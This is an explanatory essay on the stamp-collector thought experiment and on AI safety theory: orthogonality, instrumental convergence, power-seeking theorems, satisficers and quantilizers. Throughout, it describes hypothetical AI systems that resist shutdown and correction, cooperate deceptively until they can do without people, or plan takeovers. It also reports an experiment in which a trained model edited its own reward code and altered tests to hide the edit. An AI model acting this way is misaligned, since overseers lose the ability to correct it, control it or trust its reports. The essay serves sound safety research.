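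Such an agent has a practical reason to keep its camera accurate, because false observations can leave it with fewer stamps. Suppose it can place ten orders for 100 stamps each. One of two dealers always delivers and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With an accurate camera, it can try one dealer and see whether the stamps arrive. The first order brings in 50 stamps on average and the other nine bring in 900, for a total of 950. If the camera always showed a full album, the agent would learn nothing from the first order and could expect only 500 stamps from all ten.

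Hibbard acknowledged a limit to his approach. The designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description must then match the right part of that model. If the designer describes a stamp by how it looks to the camera, a photograph of a stamp may match as well as a real one. The agent would then hold up photographs instead of collecting stamps. It wouldn't strictly be deceiving itself, because the photographs would be stamps by its own definition, but the collector would get no real stamps.

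*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) distinguished between an agent cheating by tampering with the rule that calculates its reward and cheating by tampering with the information that the rule receives. A stamp-collecting agent could reprogram its stamp counter or put photographs of stamps under the counter's camera. One remedy for reprogramming is to have the agent judge future events by its current rule, as in the pill example. For false information, the paper considered basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, much as Hibbard had.

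Judging the future by the current rule stops the agent from faking the count, but Everitt and colleagues also discussed a drawback. An agent that takes into account how a new rule would change its later behavior has a reason to protect its current rule, so it may resist if the collector tries to correct a mistake in the goal. They described designs that avoid this incentive by having the agent plan as if its rule would never change, but such an agent could fail to prepare for a change that it ought to expect.

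Experiments show that trained language models can tamper in this way. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. When they then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The behavior was rare, and the researchers had deliberately rewarded cheating, but nobody had trained the model to edit its reward, so it must have generalized from the earlier tasks.

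Hay's device and Soares's robot would both collect real stamps. An AIXI agent that got its reward from a stamp counter would fake the count if it found an easy and safe enough way. A version of Hibbard's agent would collect whatever matched its description of a stamp, which might not be stamps. What a trained system would do depends on the goal it learned, if it learned anything so definite, and having earned rewards for stamps doesn't guarantee that it learned to pursue them.

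### Tea, bank balances and Stampy

According to TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020), Miles looked for a more concrete example than the "Killer Stamp Collector" in a nine-minute video of 28 February 2017. The video was the first part of a series on AI safety research, and its title refers to the same difficulty of correcting a machine's goal.

On Computerphile, and again on Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of a robot that fetches a cup of tea. Its owner successfully defines a cup of tea but forgets to mention a vase in the way. When the owner runs to press the off switch, the robot tries to stop them, because it can't fetch tea once it is off. A cleverer robot might wait to knock over the vase until the owner can't reach the switch. The example is easier to picture than a machine that searches every possible message, and it requires far less superhuman ability.

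Later in the same conversation, Miles said he disliked the tea example and replaced it with an AI that maximizes the balance of a company's bank account. He admitted that all such examples seem silly, since nobody would build a general AI to collect stamps or make tea. Greenberg thought a hedge fund's trading system would be more realistic, and Miles agreed.

The bank account also changes the answer to Soares's question. Greenberg imagined the AI hacking into the bank to raise the balance, or building a computer that could store the largest number possible. Changing a record of the stamps doesn't add any to the album. But a bank balance is itself a record, so an AI that hacked it might be doing what its goal specified. The owner wanted wealth, and would have needed to define it as something other than the balance.

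By 2021 Miles had a bot called Stampy, named after the stamp collector, on his Discord server, an online chat community that then had about a hundred members. The bot collects questions from the comments on his YouTube videos and posts them for the members to discuss. When somebody proposes an answer, other members can put stamps on it, and the bot posts it on YouTube once the stamps are worth enough.

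The value of a stamp depends on the score of the person who gives it, and that score depends on the stamps that person's answers have received. The software solves for all the scores together as a system of linear equations. Miles gives his own judgment a fixed score of one, so that the scores depend on something besides the members' opinions of each other. He wasn't sure this was strictly necessary, but he wanted the bot to follow his idea of a good answer. Because Stampy counts stamps as a sign of quality, Miles had a practical reason to care what the count measured.

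Miles also started Stampy's AI Safety Info, an interactive collection of questions and answers at AISafety.info. The site had 280 answers at its soft launch, with hundreds more in draft. Small teams of paid editors had worked on the answers during two three-month fellowships, while volunteers developed the site. The project is named after the stamp-collecting story but aims to cover existential risk from AI more broadly, for everyone from complete beginners to people who want to do research.

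The video's influence is harder to measure. Greenberg said in 2021 that some of Miles's videos on technical AI safety had close to a million views, but he didn't mention the stamp collector video. There appears to be no published study of what viewers learned from it, and view counts don't measure that. Miles suspects that videos have more influence than people admit, because someone who learned an argument from YouTube will often cite the book it came from instead. If so, citation counts would underestimate the video's effect.

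Viewers who wrote about the video drew different lessons from it. Dalcol took the story to mean that AI is dangerous because it isn't human. Panasenco took it as an illustration of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. Miles defended that thesis in a 2018 reply to commenters.

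## 2018: goals, intelligence and the means a stamp collector would use

Many commenters on the Computerphile video thought the stamp-collecting device was stupid. Some said that nothing highly intelligent would fail to see that stamps obviously aren't very important, or that real intelligence includes choosing one's own goals. Others pointed out that moral reasoning takes intelligence, so a superintelligence should be better at it than people are. On that view there is little to worry about, and if the machine did decide to kill everyone, that would presumably be the right thing to do. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suggest that people often make a similar assumption without stating it as AI systems take on more consequential work.

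Miles answered these comments in a 2018 video about the orthogonality thesis. He begins with David Hume's distinction between statements about how the world is and statements about how it ought to be. Facts alone never yield an "ought"; you need at least one "ought" to start from. If it's snowing, and it's cold when it snows, then it's cold outside, but it doesn't follow that you ought to put on a coat. That conclusion also requires the premise that you ought not to freeze to death, which is another "ought".

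Miles then defines intelligence much as Bostrom does, as skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals. This skill requires predictions, which are all answers to "is" questions. The agent's goal supplies the "ought", and an agent can be good at answering "is" questions whatever its goal is.

He then applies this definition to things that can be stupid. It's stupid to look out at a snowman and believe the day is warm, because the belief ignores the evidence. Going out in the snow without a coat is stupid for most purposes, but it may be sensible for someone who has just left a sauna. Looking for a pogo stick is a stupid way to reach a distant town, though it's a reasonable way to have fun. Each of these is stupid relative to evidence or a goal, whereas a terminal goal serves no further goal. Collecting stamps seems stupid to us because it would be a poor way to get what we want. By the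 device's standard, most of what people do is just as pointless because it produces so few stamps.

Miles agrees that an intelligent system has to choose its own instrumental goals, but he sees no reason for it to choose new terminal ones. He also distinguishes understanding morality from wanting to act on it. The device in his story understands human values perfectly and uses them only to manipulate people for stamps. If its model predicts that collectors give generously to sick children, it will write begging letters about sick children, and a better understanding of kindness would improve those letters.

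### Could such a mind exist?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and Hay's design is a fairly good argument for it. Replacing "stamps" in the third step with "bottle caps" or "people cured of malaria" would not change the model of the universe. Anyone who thinks the procedure must fail for stamps has to explain why it would work for a better goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but neither exception applies to collecting stamps.

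However, Hume's distinction doesn't fully support Miles's argument. It concerns logical inference, and minds also change in other ways. Bostrom gives the example of somebody who decides to have a child without yet valuing the child, but expects to later. A machine's goals might likewise shift as it learned more, without any valid argument from facts to values. Hay's device can't change like this because its third step is fixed. But Hume's distinction doesn't settle whether a machine that got its goal from training and is still learning would keep that goal.

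A more serious objection combines two philosophical views. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, which are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Internalists believe that anyone who judges an act wrong has at least some motive not to do it. If both are right, a machine that knew everything would know that killing people for stamps was wrong, and would therefore have some motive to stop.

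Bostrom replies that the machine might have other desires that outweigh the moral motive. For example, if the moral motive is worth a thousand stamps to the machine, it won't prevent a plan that brings in a trillion. He adds that the machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts, or that its workings might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires. Dung (2024) also rejects the objection in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

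An internalist could insist that a judgment with so little effect on behavior isn't a moral judgment. In that case, the device has no moral beliefs, only accurate predictions of what people call wrong and how they will react to it. Those predictions are all it needs to send the packets, so the device is no less dangerous if the internalist is right.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a terminal goal can be irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, which counts against Miles's view that there is nothing to judge a terminal goal by. Bostrom doesn't take sides, because the man could still be excellent at planning. A stamp collector with an irrational goal and excellent plans would be as dangerous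 as the one Miles describes.

### Would anyone build one?

The claim that a powerful AI is likely to have a goal like this is much stronger. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether arbitrary or humane. But he suspects that simple goals would be easier to build in than human values, and imagines an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. His suspicion seems right for calculating the digits of pi, which a programmer can define exactly, but less clearly right for stamps or sand, since nobody has an exact definition of either.

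Experience with people suggests that intelligence and decency go together to some degree. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, though there were exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. However, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were committed Nazis. Even if intelligence and decency were strongly correlated among scientists, we could infer little about machines, because scientists start with human feelings and grow up among other people. Greater intelligence may help them act on concerns they already have, but the stamp device has no such concerns.

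There are better reasons to doubt that future AI systems will have arbitrary goals. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) points out that a system trained for a task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any other goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares a well-trained AI to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Some philosophers add that learning from human writing makes an AI even more likely to have humane goals.

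Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, when there were plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent was rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they show much about highly capable systems, because many of the examples involve very simple agents.

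He also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons. By Miles's distinction, the answer is good evidence that the model understands what people value and weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the power. It still counts against the idea that a capable system must take a badly worded instruction literally.

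The stamp story does not need the stronger claim, because it assumes the machine's goal from the start. Anyone who uses the story to predict what real AI systems will do also needs a reason to expect their goals to be similarly indifferent to people.

### Why survival and resources are useful

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a chess robot, which has the same reason to stay switched on as Miles's tea robot. Omohundro reports that some adults in his audiences stood up and shouted at this argument, though his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily.

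Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many terminal goals favor the same means. He lists survival, keeping the same terminal goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that survives can keep working toward its goal, and matter and energy are useful for almost any project. For software, he thinks survival may matter less than keeping the goal, because a program can copy itself. If someone destroyed one computer running the stamp collector, an identical copy elsewhere could continue collecting.

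Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that a country may seek power without wanting to wipe out its competitors if it gives even modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

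These are good objections to a general prediction about intelligent agents, but they are close to their weakest when applied to the stamp collector, because it has no other values and measures every loss in stamps.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support its conclusions about danger. Hay's design defines promotion for his device as raising the expected number of stamps.

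### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the convergence thesis mathematically. It models an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with some reward, and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the most reward possible. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

For example, suppose a machine can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four utilities are drawn independently at random from the same continuous range, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the best one requires staying on. If staying on offered a thousand outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99.9%.

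Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by rearranging rewards. Any four different utilities, such as 0, 1, 5 and 20, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the 20 goes to an outcome the agent can reach only by staying on, and in the other six it goes to shutdown. In their theorem, "most" refers to the share of such rearrangements. Roughly, if the long-run possibilities in one direction include a relabeled copy of those in another, at least as many rearrangements favor the first direction as the second. The result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future.

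In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favor staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

People take more from the theorem than it proves. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledged that learned behavior is rarely optimal in complex environments, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards instead of picking them blindly.

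Gallow asks how much such results show even if the goals are random. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. In the small example, suppose that chance, not the machine, picks among the three outcomes after it stays on. Staying on is then worth the average of three random utilities, which is as likely to be below the utility of shutdown as above it, so the probability that the machine prefers to stay on falls from three in four to one in two.

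The advantage of staying on therefore comes from the later choice. Gallow agrees that an agent with random desires is biased toward actions that leave more choices for later. He also finds biases toward actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, toward keeping one's present desires. He denies that any of these amounts to a general bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

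He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth", but that these don't on their own make catastrophe the default outcome.

The three-in-four figure also assumes that nothing stops the machine from staying on. Suppose it has to resist its owner, succeeds with probability p, and gets a utility of 0 if it fails. The other utilities are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of three such numbers averages 0.75, and the chance that the utility of shutdown falls below any given number in that range equals that number, so the probability that resisting has the higher expected utility is 0.75p. That is 50% when resistance works two times in three, and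 7.5% when it works one time in ten.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing, which brings about roughly what would have happened if it had been off. In the small example, this adds the shutdown outcome to the three the agent can already reach by staying on, so staying on is never worse. A random agent is more likely to choose the option with strictly more power in this sense.

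Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of ½, leaving the rest at ⅙ each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers to rule out the bad one, because its expected value is then 1 instead of ⅚. If the agent values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it prefers to raise that outcome's probability, for an expected value of ½ instead of ⅓. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict every such choice without more information about the agents' goals. He makes an exception for near-absolute power, which would tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless they had to give up too much for it or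 already had very good prospects without it.

Thorstad objects to using the number of states to predict what a machine will do. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a place called Dreamland, which the machine can never leave but where it can move among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. With nine states in Dreamland and three outcomes behind staying on, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times in four. If the count is a good guide, designers can make machines safe by offering them many harmless states. But if a sensible machine would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

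### What follows from stamps alone

The stamp collector has a particular goal, not a random one. As Thorstad says of agents in general, it maximizes its own values and not rearrangements of them. If shutdown would leave 500 stamps and the three other outcomes would leave 400, 300 and 200, the machine accepts shutdown, even though staying on would be best under 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of those numbers. To predict what it does, we need facts about stamps and about the world. Bostrom lists this as a separate way to predict a superintelligence. If we know what goal its designers gave it, we can ask what would achieve that goal.

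Suppose that on 1 July, Hay's device has 400,000 stamps and another 100,000 in the post. If left running, it will collect two million more by the end of the year. The collector goes to switch it off, and the device can prevent the shutdown, but doing so would reduce its total by 50,000 stamps. It would end the year with 500,000 stamps if it allowed the shutdown and 2,450,000 if it prevented it, so it prevents it. This explanation doesn't require the device to fear death, and it doesn't rely on a theorem about other goals.

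The same calculation can favor shutdown. On 31 December, when no further stamps can arrive in time, the device has no reason to give up even one stamp to stay on. If it has already released a virus that will keep ordering stamps without it, shutting down in July may not reduce its total. If a reliable collector offered three million extra stamps for permission to switch it off in July, it would accept, because its total would then be 3.5 million.

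Resources work in the same way. Suppose the device must forgo one million stamps to acquire a printing works that makes 200,000 a month. If it acquires the works on 1 January, it gets 2.4 million stamps by the end of the year, a gain of 1.4 million. If it waits until 1 October, it gets only 600,000, so it does better without the works. If only old stamps count, money or influence over their owners would be more useful than a printing works. Without the year-end deadline, the device could search for materials well beyond the earth, as Bostrom expects of a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

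The device would usually protect its goal too, for the same reason that it would refuse to become a bottle-cap collector, but there are exceptions. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a very poor system that might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. Likewise, the device would let a dealer turn it into a coin collector in exchange for five million stamps if it expected to get only three million otherwise.

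In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. They reason that it requires an agent to take the means only to goals it has, so an agent that gives up a goal no longer needs to take the means to it. They may be right about rationality, but Hay's device would still give a low score to a sequence that turns it into a coin collector in March if few stamps follow, whether or not the change would be irrational.

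The device's treatment of people depends on the same comparison. In January, it may need the collector to pay for postage and answer questions from the bank, so it has reason to be helpful. By June, it may have its own income, and the collector may have become the person most likely to switch it off. Bostrom warns against relying on an AI that cooperates only as a means to something else, because its behavior could change as soon as it expected to do better without people. The device's goal would not have changed since January, and its months of good behavior would have given the collector no warning.

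## 2019–2020: attempts to make the collector stop at enough

Hay's device has a reason to resist shutdown because there are always more stamps to collect. The obvious fix is to tell it how many are enough. Rob Miles examined ways of doing this in two videos, one on maximizers and satisficers in 2019 and one on quantilizers in 2020. He explained the simplest one again on Clearer Thinking in 2021, using money in a bank account instead of stamps.

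### A ceiling of 100 stamps

A utility function capped at 100 stamps, min(stamps, 100), makes the machine turn down the 1% chance of 10¹⁵ stamps, but it doesn't make the machine stop once it has ordered enough.

Suppose that each order of 100 stamps has an independent 95% chance of arriving, and that ordering costs the machine nothing.

| Orders placed | Chance that none arrives | Expected utility | Gain from the last order |
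|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 99.75 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 99.9875 | 0.2375 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹³ | just under 100 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Each extra order adds less certainty than the last but always adds some, so a maximizer always places another. After ten orders, the collector, who wanted 100 stamps, can expect about 950. Miles explained that a cap on utility fails because "there's no cap on the available certainty". He expected a capped machine to far overshoot its target, or to build ever more equipment to check that it had reached it.

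Real orders aren't independent. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a postal strike that stops every delivery, all the orders will fail about once in a thousand times, whether the machine places ten or a hundred. It then gains more from preventing a strike than from placing more orders. The collector could also threaten the album by switching the machine off too early or giving the stamps away. A capped machine therefore still has some reason to control people, though it would gain only a fraction of a stamp on average.

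Capping utility at 100 stamps solved only part of the problem, because an unlimited search will still find every extreme way of making those 100 stamps more certain. If the model is never uncertain, as in the simplest reading of Hay's design, every sequence of packets that leads to at least 100 stamps scores exactly 100, so the rule doesn't favor ordering stamps over spreading a virus. Miles made the same point about a bank balance capped at a million dollars, where theft and an enormous loan are still among the best options.

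### How much a capped machine has to gain

A capped machine still has much less reason to choose risky plans. Suppose ordinary orders leave it with a 0.1% chance of missing its target, for an expected utility of 99.9. It could also try to take over the postal service, which would remove that risk if the attempt succeeded, but the police would seize the album if it failed. The machine would choose the takeover only if the chance of success were above 99.9%. A machine with unbounded utility would choose it with a 1% chance of success if it could get 10¹⁵ stamps that way.

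This is a substantial improvement as long as people can resist, since a plan to overpower them would rarely be that reliable. But it only works if the machine risks losing its stamps when it fails. If nobody could trace a failed attempt, the machine would lose nothing by trying, so it would try even with a tiny chance of success. If a failed attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading the police to the album, the machine would try whenever its chance of success was above about 50%.

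The ordinary options also have to be reliable. If only 30% of orders arrived and the machine could place just one, it would choose a takeover with a 40% chance of success. Greater intelligence can make a takeover more or less likely, because a smarter machine may find a more reliable way to take over but may also be more certain that its ordinary orders will arrive.

The designer can add a penalty for effort. If each order subtracts one unit of utility, the second order is worth placing because it adds 4.75, but the third adds only 0.2375, so the machine stops at two. Without the ceiling, the same penalty would make little difference, because a gamble worth 10¹³ units would outweigh the penalty for almost any amount of effort.

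The penalty also has to measure the right thing. If it counts each packet the collector sends, a short virus may add less to it than a long correspondence with a dealer. If it counts the collector's own computation, the collector can keep it low by making other people's computers do the work.

A penalty for side effects deals with the harm more directly. If the machine loses 1,000 units for each person it harms, it will reject a plan that would otherwise add 0.1 to its expected utility if the plan has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of harming somebody. This works for the harms that the designer remembers to include. Miles warned on Clearer Thinking that if a system protects the 20 things you care about most, the 21st is still "fair game". A penalty for every change to the world would cover the 21st thing too, but even an ordinary stamp order changes the dealer's stock and puts a parcel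 on a van, so the designer would still need to specify which changes matter.

### Satisficers

A machine with a ceiling and a penalty in its utility function is still a maximizer. A satisficer instead accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who was writing about the limits of minds rather than their dangers. *Satisficing* (2022) quotes his 1955 proposal to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behavior suited to the information and computing power organisms actually have.

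With a threshold of 90, the stamp satisficer can place one order, which has an expected utility of 95, and stop. However, ten orders also pass the threshold, and so does a reliable takeover of the postal service. The rule doesn't specify which acceptable action to choose. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable action it finds will probably buy some stamps if it considers ordinary purchases first, but it might come to a virus first if it works through every possible sequence of packets in numerical order.

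A higher threshold makes this worse. If the risk of a postal strike keeps ordinary orders from scoring above 99.9, a satisficer with a threshold of 99.95 has to find some way around the strike.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer may also turn into the kind of agent it was meant to replace. His reasoning starts from an inequality:

E(U, if an agent maximizing U exists) ≥ E(U, if an otherwise equal agent satisficing U exists)

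A satisficer sometimes takes a worse action than a maximizer, which always takes the one with the highest expected utility. So if a satisficer has a plan that passes its threshold, it could also pass by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting its new self do the rest. For an agent that can already edit its own program, that may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers find a very good way to forbid this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. He made an exception for cases where other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

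Some readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer might not be enough to meet the threshold, whereas becoming a maximizer would be. A commenter called BruceyB then gave a game-show example, adapted here by replacing paperclips with stamps and multiplying every number by ten. The satisficer's threshold is 90 stamps, and a host tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the satisficer gets 80 stamps. If it lands heads, the host offers the satisficer 90 stamps, but gives it 100 if it refuses them.

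The satisficer knows that it would accept the 90, because 90 meets its threshold. Before the toss, it therefore expects ½ × 80 + ½ × 90 = 85 stamps, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 100 and expects ½ × 80 + ½ × 100 = 90. The satisficer can therefore meet its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer.

The example works only if the satisficer decides one step at a time. If it could choose a whole strategy before the toss, it would plan to refuse the 90 stamps and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong accepted this but concluded from it that a satisficer of this kind would often behave like a maximizer already. Another commenter pointed out that the two would still differ wherever several strategies passed the threshold, since the satisficer could choose any of them.

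Armstrong's title overstates his argument. Once its threshold is met, a satisficer doesn't prefer a higher expected utility, so the inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to it. It might become one if that were easier, as he suggests, but this depends on the task. Ordering 100 stamps from a dealer takes a few data packets and is probably easier than writing a good maximizer.

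Commenters on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* noted that forbidding the satisficer to edit its own program wouldn't solve the problem, because it could build a separate maximizer. If it wrote a copy of Hay's device and switched it on, the expected number of stamps would easily pass 90, and the copy would keep collecting long after the satisficer had enough. Another reader thought that a satisficer might prefer modest requests, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. This is plausible when the requests are likely to succeed, but a satisficer doesn't have to choose the action most likely to succeed.

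Part of the disagreement was about whether to define "enough" in the utility function or with a separate threshold. A satisficer that counts every stamp accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ stamps because the expected number is 1,000, although it will almost certainly get none. If its utility is capped at 100, the same gamble has an expected utility of only 10⁻¹⁰, and the satisficer rejects it. One critic wanted to use such a cap instead of a threshold. Armstrong replied that the result would be a maximizer with bounded utility, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about definitions.

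The counting argument about shutdown applies to satisficers too. In the example where shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to three, a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes that pass its threshold also stays on three times in four. According to LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Satisficer*, Alex Turner published a general argument in 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power. As with maximizers, this doesn't settle what a stamp-collecting agent would do.

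### A range instead of a threshold

A threshold allows plans that bring in far too many stamps. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considered agents that try to keep expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. He showed that such an agent generally won't rewrite itself as a maximizer, because a maximizer may exceed the upper limit. If the stamp machine must keep the expected number of stamps between 90 and 110, it can't release a virus that it expects to bring in two million.

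However, the machine can reach an expected total of 100 stamps by drawing a random number, releasing the virus with probability one in 20,000, and otherwise doing nothing. Armstrong identified this as the design's weakness, because nothing prevents the agent from mixing an extreme plan with a deliberately useless one.

The problem is worse with the capped utility function. Suppose the range is 90 to 96, and the machine has a takeover plan that is certain to yield at least 100 stamps. If it uses a random number to carry out the takeover 95% of the time and do nothing the other 5%, its expected utility is 95. A single honest order also has a 95% chance of scoring 100 and a 5% chance of scoring nothing. A commenter had suggested limiting the variance of the result as well as its average, but that wouldn't help here, because the two plans have the same probability of every score. A rule based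 only on those scores can't distinguish them, so a safer rule has to take into account how the machine gets the stamps.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed making the collector stop at enough by comparing each plan with what a trusted source would do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal, and Taylor's paper was due to appear at a workshop in 2016.

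A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as the plans a person might try, weighted by how likely the person is to try each. It sorts them by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random, with the same relative weights. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer limited to plans the person might try.

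Suppose an ordinary collector would choose among four plans with these invented probabilities:

| Plan | Expected stamps | Chance that the person picks it | Chance that a 0.1-quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 2,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Letters to collectors everywhere | 170,000 | 4% | 40% |
| Bids in online auctions | 920 | 20% | 59.999% |
| One order from a dealer | 95 | 75.9999% | 0 |

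The virus and the letters together make up just over 4% of the person's choices, so auction bids fill the rest of the best tenth. The quantilizer would collect about 68,600 stamps on average, nearly ten times as many as the person. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing the virus, which a maximizer would release every time.

This limit doesn't depend on the numbers in the table. Write D(a) for the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The best fraction of the distribution has a total probability of q. To turn it into a distribution of its own, the quantilizer divides each probability in it by q, so that they add up to 1. A plan that lies wholly inside the fraction therefore gets D(a)/q, a plan on the boundary gets less, and a plan below it gets nothing. In every case:

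Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

With q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so a harmful plan with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most one in 100,000. This limit is the same whether the virus would bring in two million stamps or 10¹⁵, because a higher score can move it to the top of the list but can't give it a larger share of the choices.

The same reasoning limits the average harm. If c(a) is the harm that plan a does, and no plan has a negative harm, then:

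Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The designer doesn't have to know what the harms are. If the person's plans do an average of one dollar of damage, a 0.1-quantilizer's plans do an average of at most ten dollars, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most a hundred. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. If no plan may become more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, the collector gets the most stamps by raising the probability of the best plan to that limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

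Quantilizers also avoid Armstrong's problem if building a maximizer is rare in the trusted distribution. As MIRI explained, maximizing is one way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If one person in a million would respond to a shortage of stamps by building Hay's device, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000 tries.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound covers a single choice. If a quantilizer makes 100,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with about 10% if the trusted person had chosen each time instead.

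Repeated use is more dangerous when a harmful plan has several steps. Suppose a plan to release a virus has six steps, and the person has a one-in-ten chance of going on at each one, so they complete the plan one time in a million. If the next step always has the highest expected utility, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it every time and always completes the plan. The designer can avoid this by having the machine quantilize once over plans for the whole year, but that requires a trusted distribution of year-long plans, which is much harder to get than examples of single messages.

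A poor distribution also weakens the guarantee. If 5% of the person's plans are frauds, and those frauds bring in the most stamps, a 0.1-quantilizer commits fraud half the time. If 10% are frauds, it always commits fraud. The bound holds in both cases, because fraud is at most ten times as likely as it would be with the person, but this gives little protection when the person already commits fraud often.

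The guarantee also weakens performance. A brilliant, harmless plan that a person would think of once in a million times has the same limit on its probability as the virus, so a 0.1-quantilizer almost never uses it. A designer who wants such plans can lower q to one in a million, but the limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster then rises to 100%. In the table above, that quantilizer would release the virus every time. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

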